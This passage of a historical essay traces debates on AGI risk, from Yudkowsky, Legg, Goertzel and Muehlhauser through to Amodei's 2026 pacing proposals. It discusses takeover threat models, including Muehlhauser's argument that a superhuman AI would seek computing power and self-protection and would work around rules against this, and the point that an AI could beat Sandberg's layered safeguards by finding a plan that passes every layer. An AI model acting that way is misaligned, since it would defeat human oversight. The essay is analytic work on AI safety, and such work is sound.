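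Suppose, for illustration, that *s* is 1% and that a careful project would certainly be first if it launched now, but its AI would have only a 5% chance of being safe. After ten more years of research, that chance would rise to 50%, but somebody else might have built an AI by then. If the project still has a 20% chance of being first, waiting gives a 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 1% = 10.8% chance that the first AI is safe, which is better than 5%. If it has only a 5% chance of being first, waiting gives about 3.5%, so it should launch now.

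Yudkowsky was in effect claiming that *q* was close to zero for anyone who launched soon, and Legg that *r* was close to zero for anyone who waited long enough. Both claims could be true. When Legg said that the institute was unlikely to build AGI first, another commenter replied, "then we're all doomed".

The formula also treats the rivals' speed as fixed. If every builder who believes they are more careful than the others hurries to beat them, they all have less time for safety. Builders are also badly placed to judge how careful they are compared with their rivals. Carl Shulman, another commenter, said the argument for cutting precautions to beat a more reckless rival wasn't wrong in itself, but went wrong when people used it in a biased way.

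Other commenters doubted that theory would get anywhere. One compared Yudkowsky to a man who plans to write the Great American Novel by thinking about it all his life. Nick Tarleton answered that the plan sounds much better if a bad novel could destroy the world. Goertzel, more politely, pointed out that many academics already did theoretical AI research, and said he was glad that people were pursuing both theory and practice. He doubted that theory alone would produce a big breakthrough, but he thought that if a practical project such as his own produced one, people like Yudkowsky would be well placed to advise on the next steps.

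Legg still took the danger seriously after co-founding a company that might cause it. In May 2023, he signed a one-sentence public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

In October 2010, Goertzel blogged about his plans for OpenCog, and readers influenced by the Singularity Institute filled the comments with warnings. One told him that anyone who went ahead without being completely sure of an AGI's safety was "committing the Holocaust". Later that month, Goertzel answered with an essay about what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", the claim that building advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race.

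Goertzel agreed that AGI might wipe out humanity, but not that it probably would. He had never found a clear argument for the stronger claim in print, so he reconstructed one from conversations and his reading. It had four premises, and Robin Hanson quoted Goertzel's response to each in *Goertzel on Friendly AI* (2010).

The argument begins with the claim that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to people. Goertzel found this reasonably plausible. He thought great intelligence might bring a feeling of connection with other beings, but was no more certain of this than of the opposite. He later added that the claim was irrelevant, because nobody planned to pick a mind at random.

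The next premise is that human values are fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values would soon drift towards something that cared little for people. Goertzel disagreed, and took the changes in human values over time and their differences between cultures as a sign that they are robust. But the people who changed them all had similar human brains and bodies. Wide variation within one species is little evidence of what would happen to a mind that gets one of these values slightly wrong and then redesigns itself.

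The argument's third premise is that a hard takeoff is fairly likely once an AGI reaches a certain level of intelligence, and that people will have little hope of stopping it. Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely before an AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent person. He expected the path to that level to be fairly gradual, which would give people warning.

The argument's last premise is that a hard takeoff would end badly unless it started from a provably Friendly design. Goertzel had no strong view on how likely this was. He thought it would depend on features of the AGI that researchers would discover by experimenting with early versions.

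Goertzel was right that possible isn't the same as highly likely. If there is a 50% chance of a hard takeoff, and a 50% chance that one would end in disaster with an AGI that merely seems friendly, the risk from a hard takeoff is 25%. That wouldn't justify telling a builder that he is almost certain to kill everyone, but it would justify a great deal of caution. Goertzel offered no estimate low enough to make caution unnecessary.

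Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof applies to the real world only if its assumptions do, and those assumptions would include physical theories, which physicists sometimes revise. Someone would also have to turn "friendliness" into a precise goal, though people understand it mostly by intuition. Goertzel had sketched a design called GOLEM that might keep its original goal through repeated self-modification, but it needed far more computing power than anyone could supply. He suspected that any highly intelligent system with realistic resources would be partly unpredictable.

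Instead, he wanted researchers to build artificial toddlers, laboratory assistants, video game characters and robot butlers, and study their behavior. Humanity would then decide whether to go on to superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over people and keep dangerous technology in check. "You don't have to kill my grandma to avoid the Holocaust!" he wrote, because he thought that refusing to build AGI at all would also lead to deaths, since AGI could cure diseases.

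That same month, Goertzel estimated that a team of 33 people could probably build the toddler in five years for $25 million.

Hanson agreed that a small team was unlikely to save the world with a provably safe design, but for different reasons. He doubted that one unnoticed machine in a basement could take over the world within a month. But he expected machine intelligence to make the economy suddenly grow much faster, and competition to produce creatures whose values people would dislike. He accepted this in much the same way he accepted that people today differ from their ancestors, and thought that trying to prevent it with a world government would be more dangerous.

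In the essay, Goertzel named Hanson, Bostrom and Ray Kurzweil as knowledgeable people who didn't accept the Scary Idea. Bostrom soon became less supportive. In a review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) reported that Bostrom now wanted heavy regulation of advanced AI, perhaps restricting it to a few government-approved researchers.

### The dialogue with Muehlhauser

Between January and May 2012, Goertzel debated these questions by email with Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute. Goertzel complained that the institute's supporters often claimed AGI was almost sure to destroy humanity but, when challenged, said only that the risk wasn't zero. He asked them to publish a proper argument or admit they were relying on intuition. Muehlhauser conceded that many people at the institute held the Scary Idea and that nobody there had published a clear, formal argument for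 it that satisfied him. He promised to write up whatever he still believed after working through the argument.

They then discussed whether a superintelligence could have a ridiculous goal, such as turning every molecule in the universe into a picture of Mickey Mouse. Muehlhauser thought it could, because intelligence is the ability to achieve goals and doesn't determine which goals a mind has. He saw no reason for such a machine to give up its goal, since that would mean fewer pictures.

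Goertzel accepted that any level of intelligence might in principle go with almost any goal, but he doubted this happened in practice. He proposed an "Interdependency Thesis", that a mind's intelligence and its goals depend on each other in subtle ways. He doubted that a real mind could be driven entirely by explicit goals, because working everything out from them takes too much computing. He thought a mind that also relied on less conscious processes might drift away from a stupid goal as it dealt with the world. When Muehlhauser asked what made a goal stupid, Goertzel said it was being out of harmony with the cosmos, though he admitted this wasn't a precise definition.

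This argument fits oddly with Goertzel's 2002 expectation that rewriting would wear away an AI's Friendliness. If goals drift, an AI may lose a kind goal in the same way as a ridiculous one. Goertzel needed the cosmos to favour kindness, but he had only an intuition that it did.

Muehlhauser also expected many intelligent machines to seek more computing power and better self-protection, because these help with a wide range of goals. If programmers added a rule against this, he argued, a superhuman AGI would have a reason to find a way around it. Goertzel replied that a "wide range" of goals need not include the goals people would actually build in. He also thought, mistakenly, that the prediction assumed AIs would compete and evolve. A single machine with no rivals can still work out that more computers would help it. But Goertzel was right that the argument doesn't show how far a particular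 machine would go to get them.

In his last message, Goertzel said that a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, whereas stopping someone else's takes an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria. This is a fairly accurate description of democratic societies. It is also a suitable standard for most projects, because they mainly endanger the people who choose to take part. But Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser were worried about a project whose failure would kill people who had never agreed to it.

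### From a small team to a worldwide ban

Yudkowsky's 2008 argument was about his own plans, but in March 2023 he applied it to everyone. Thousands of people had just signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months, and he wrote in *Time* that this wasn't nearly enough. He thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years, and that nobody could learn from a failed first attempt because it would kill everyone.

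Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would close the big computing clusters, track every specialised chip sold, and lower the limit on computing power as training methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, he wanted the others to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war. A reporter soon asked about his article at a White House press briefing.

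In 2000 Yudkowsky had condemned Leitl for a similar threat, partly because anyone who feared a technology could claim the same right to attack. But Leitl had spoken of acting on his own judgement, whereas Yudkowsky now wanted governments to agree on a rule and announce it beforehand, so that a country could avoid an attack by closing the data centre. By 2023 the leading AI systems also needed huge numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors could look for.

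But a treaty doesn't fully answer his old objection, because Yudkowsky would enforce it even against countries that had never signed it. Supporters of his proposal pointed out that Israel had bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected one in Syria in 2007 without starting a wider war, but neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons.

His view of what would happen if AGI development went ahead had changed even more than his view of force. In 2000 he thought a careful team had a fair chance of success, and that delay would expose people to other disasters. In 2023 he thought everyone would die if anybody built AGI. If he was right, even a terrible war would be the lesser evil, but someone who puts the risk at 5% has much less reason to threaten a nuclear power.

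Other early Extropians have argued publicly against such restrictions. Max More contrasted "existential risk" with "existential opportunity" in an article that year. The futurist David Wood (2023) objected that More seemed to offer only two choices, stopping AI out of fear or hurrying to enjoy its benefits. Mark Miller, a senior fellow at the Foresight Institute, debated Yudkowsky for four hours. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks*, Miller argued that a pause would make a single superintelligence more likely to end up in control of everything, which he considered the greatest danger. Yudkowsky held almost the opposite view in 2000, when he feared a world with a thousand AIs and hoped for one.

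In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) argued that a ban in the West would hand the technology to China, rogue states and criminals, and that the only real protection against a bad superintelligence was a good one. Max More had used the first argument against Bill Joy. The second depends on somebody knowing how to make a good superintelligence, which the two sides dispute.

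### Goertzel's reply to "everyone dies"

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, Goertzel recalled that Yudkowsky had visited Webmind in 2000 to persuade its staff to think hard about safety and perhaps to stop, and had also shown him Flare, Yudkowsky's own language for building an AGI. Goertzel saw this as a decades-long contradiction. Yudkowsky's 2008 post largely answers this charge, because in it he admitted that he had been wrong to think he was ready to build AGI.

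Much of Goertzel's case was the same as in 2010. He still thought it was a mistake to infer that AGI will kill everyone from the fact that it might. But he now had evidence from large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. He argued that developers could influence how LLMs behaved through training, so machines could evidently learn values. He also thought LLMs supported his view that intelligence and values go together. Mammals tend to be both more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles, he wrote, and humans extend their compassion further than most other mammals.

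The comparison with animals is weak. Mammals feed and protect their young, so they evolved to care for reasons unrelated to solving problems, and no AI has that history. The evidence from LLMs supports only part of his claim. If training can make a model behave well, its makers have some control over its values. But the same methods could train a similar model to behave badly, which suggests that the values come from training rather than intelligence.

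A commenter on the essay pointed out that the book's claim is narrower than Goertzel made it sound. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote about a superintelligence built with anything remotely like current techniques, not about every possible AGI. Goertzel didn't expect LLMs to become AGI, and was building Hyperon, a system based on different principles, which he hoped could reflect on itself and act morally. He and Yudkowsky therefore both distrusted the main method in use, though Goertzel objected mainly that it wouldn't produce a human-level mind.

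Goertzel also wanted thousands or millions of people to build and govern AGI together, so that no small group could impose its aims. He feared that alarm about AI would drive the work underground or give control of it to a few companies. Spreading control reduces the danger of a selfish owner, which Hibbard had worried about, but it does less to prevent accidents, because a single careless group can cause one. Goertzel also thought that halting development was by then nearly impossible.

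John Clark (2025), in *Why Yudkowsky is probably wrong*, wrote on a successor to the Extropians list that he agreed with nearly all of Goertzel's essay. In 1998 he had doubted that anyone could hardwire good behaviour into a mind much cleverer than its makers, so he rejected Yudkowsky's remedy long before he rejected the prediction of doom.

### The reunion of January 2026

In December 2025, Natasha Vita-More invited members of the same list to watch an online discussion among four old friends. In *AI and Human Change*, Vita-More (2025) complained that people were reducing the debate to a choice between total prohibition and unquestioned acceleration. The Human+ AI Project held the discussion on 9 January 2026. Peter Voss introduced it, and Yudkowsky debated Vita-More, Max More and Anders Sandberg.

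Yudkowsky's main argument was that developers train LLMs as "black boxes", without knowing in detail how they work, and so can never be sure what a much more intelligent version would do. Mindplex reports that he now regards Friendly AI as a failed project, because the field chose black boxes over designs that people could understand. The Mindplex writer, a transhumanist who openly sided with Yudkowsky's opponents, replied that any sufficiently complex system, including another person, may be a black box to some degree. But a dangerous person has roughly the strength of one human being, and other people can usually stop them.

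More repeated his argument from 2000 that everyone alive is dying of old age, and that AGI could help. According to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), he also asked why AIs with different designs and training would all turn against people. Yudkowsky answered that none of them has to be hostile, because a machine with a thousand goals that don't include human welfare will treat people much as a machine with one such goal would. This explains why variety alone wouldn't protect anyone, but Yudkowsky assumes that none of the AIs would care about people, which is what More was questioning.

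Sandberg took a middle position. He didn't expect anyone to prove a complicated mind safe, and instead proposed stacking many imperfect safeguards, like slices of Swiss cheese whose holes don't line up. If five safeguards each miss one attack in ten, and they fail independently, only one attack in 100,000 gets through. But the failures may not be independent, because an AI more intelligent than its guards could look for the one plan that passes every layer. Stellar Moments says Sandberg conceded that the safeguards would eventually fail, and that the practical question was whether people could add enough layers.

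Vita-More asked Yudkowsky what he would do about people who broke an agreement not to build AI. He imagined a treaty between the United States and China that North Korea defied, and said the two powers would then bomb North Korea's data centres with conventional weapons. Sandberg thought treaties had more force than people assumed, but he expected enforcement to become harder as AI needed less hardware, since a small cluster of computers may be easier to hide than a uranium enrichment plant.

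According to Stellar Moments, Yudkowsky also came closer to Leitl's position than he had in 2000. He had some hope for making humans more intelligent, because many people are already friendly and one could check whether they stayed that way. He imagined a hundred extremely cautious uploads who would alter one member of the group, watch what happened, and proceed slowly. Leitl had wanted to hold AI back until mature uploads existed, for much the same reason. Sandberg has also long favoured uploading, though he admitted it was slow and expensive.

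The organiser, the Human+ AI Project, accused Yudkowsky of treating a possible outcome as inevitable, and said his story of a paperclip-maximising machine left out the feedback and oversight that shape real systems. It plans another discussion, with Goertzel and Voss taking part.

### What the builders wanted in late 2026

The most prominent call to slow down in 2026 came from an AI builder, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically fast since about the summer, and that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on safety could keep up. He still thought that not building AI would deprive people of enormous benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. He wrote that progress would seem fast even at the slower pace.

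In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei argued that the risk from building AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Although he didn't want a general pause, he proposed laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

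Amodei's position resembles Legg's in 2008 more than Yudkowsky's. He wants careful companies to be among the first and to learn about safety from the systems they build. Unlike Legg, he wants the law to slow all the leading competitors at once, so that a careful company doesn't lose the race by waiting. A delay of three months at each step is still far shorter than the thirty years Yudkowsky thought safety might take. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserted, but hardly argued, that AI would turn out well if everybody did their job.

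Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably to the September essay. Karpf agreed that a commercial race was dangerous, but he didn't think the industry should regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, also opposed the plan, telling the companies that they were free to slow down by themselves and should stop asking for something in return. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reported that Sacks wanted product liability, rather than a system of government approval, to discipline AI companies. In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he said, "I think this is becoming a panic." In December, according to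 Axios, he called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that powerful companies were shaping the rules to suit themselves.

Liability gives companies a reason to avoid harm they could afford to pay for, but much less reason to avoid a disaster whose damages would exceed their assets, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Liability also can't solve Legg's problem, because a company that slows down alone may be overtaken by one that doesn't.

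Sacks had a better point about who would have to obey the rules. In October he criticised a bill, which he said Anthropic had written, covering models trained with more than 10^25 operations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduced his warning that the bill would eventually cover much smaller companies. A fixed limit applies to more people as computing gets cheaper. If the price halves every two years, a training run that costs $32 million today will cost $1 million in ten years. Hibbard's 2003 draft had the same weakness. Legislators could address this by raising the limit over time, but Yudkowsky wanted to lower it because better methods would let people build dangerous systems with less computing power.

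### Predictions that AI has begun to test

Legg's forecast that powerful AI would arrive before a solution to Friendliness looks right so far. In 2026, Amodei was asking for more time because safety work had fallen behind. The same evidence counts against Alon Halevy's 2001 claim that friendliness would be easy compared with building an intelligent machine. Legg also seems to have been right that theorists would miss important things without a concrete design. Much of the early work on Friendly AI assumed that programmers would understand the system they were writing, but the leading companies ended up training systems that nobody fully understands.

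Max More had said in 2000 that people would never agree to give up a valuable technology. AI companies did ignore the 2023 call for a six-month pause. But he expected competition to make restraint hopeless, and by 2026 the heads of several leading companies publicly favoured slowing down together. It isn't yet clear whether they will slow down.

In September 2000, Yudkowsky predicted that one group would create one mind, and that this mind would create the Singularity. That prediction has held up less well. Amodei describes a world with "a sizable number of actors" able to build powerful AI. Goertzel had expected gradual progress through early systems that people could study, and developers now test their models and try to look inside them, much as he recommended. His forecast of an AGI toddler within five years was never tested because he didn't raise the $25 million.

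None of this shows how a takeoff would go. People in the early debate disagreed most about what would happen once an AI could redesign itself with little human help. Amodei's proposed waiting period is meant to keep companies from reaching that point too quickly.
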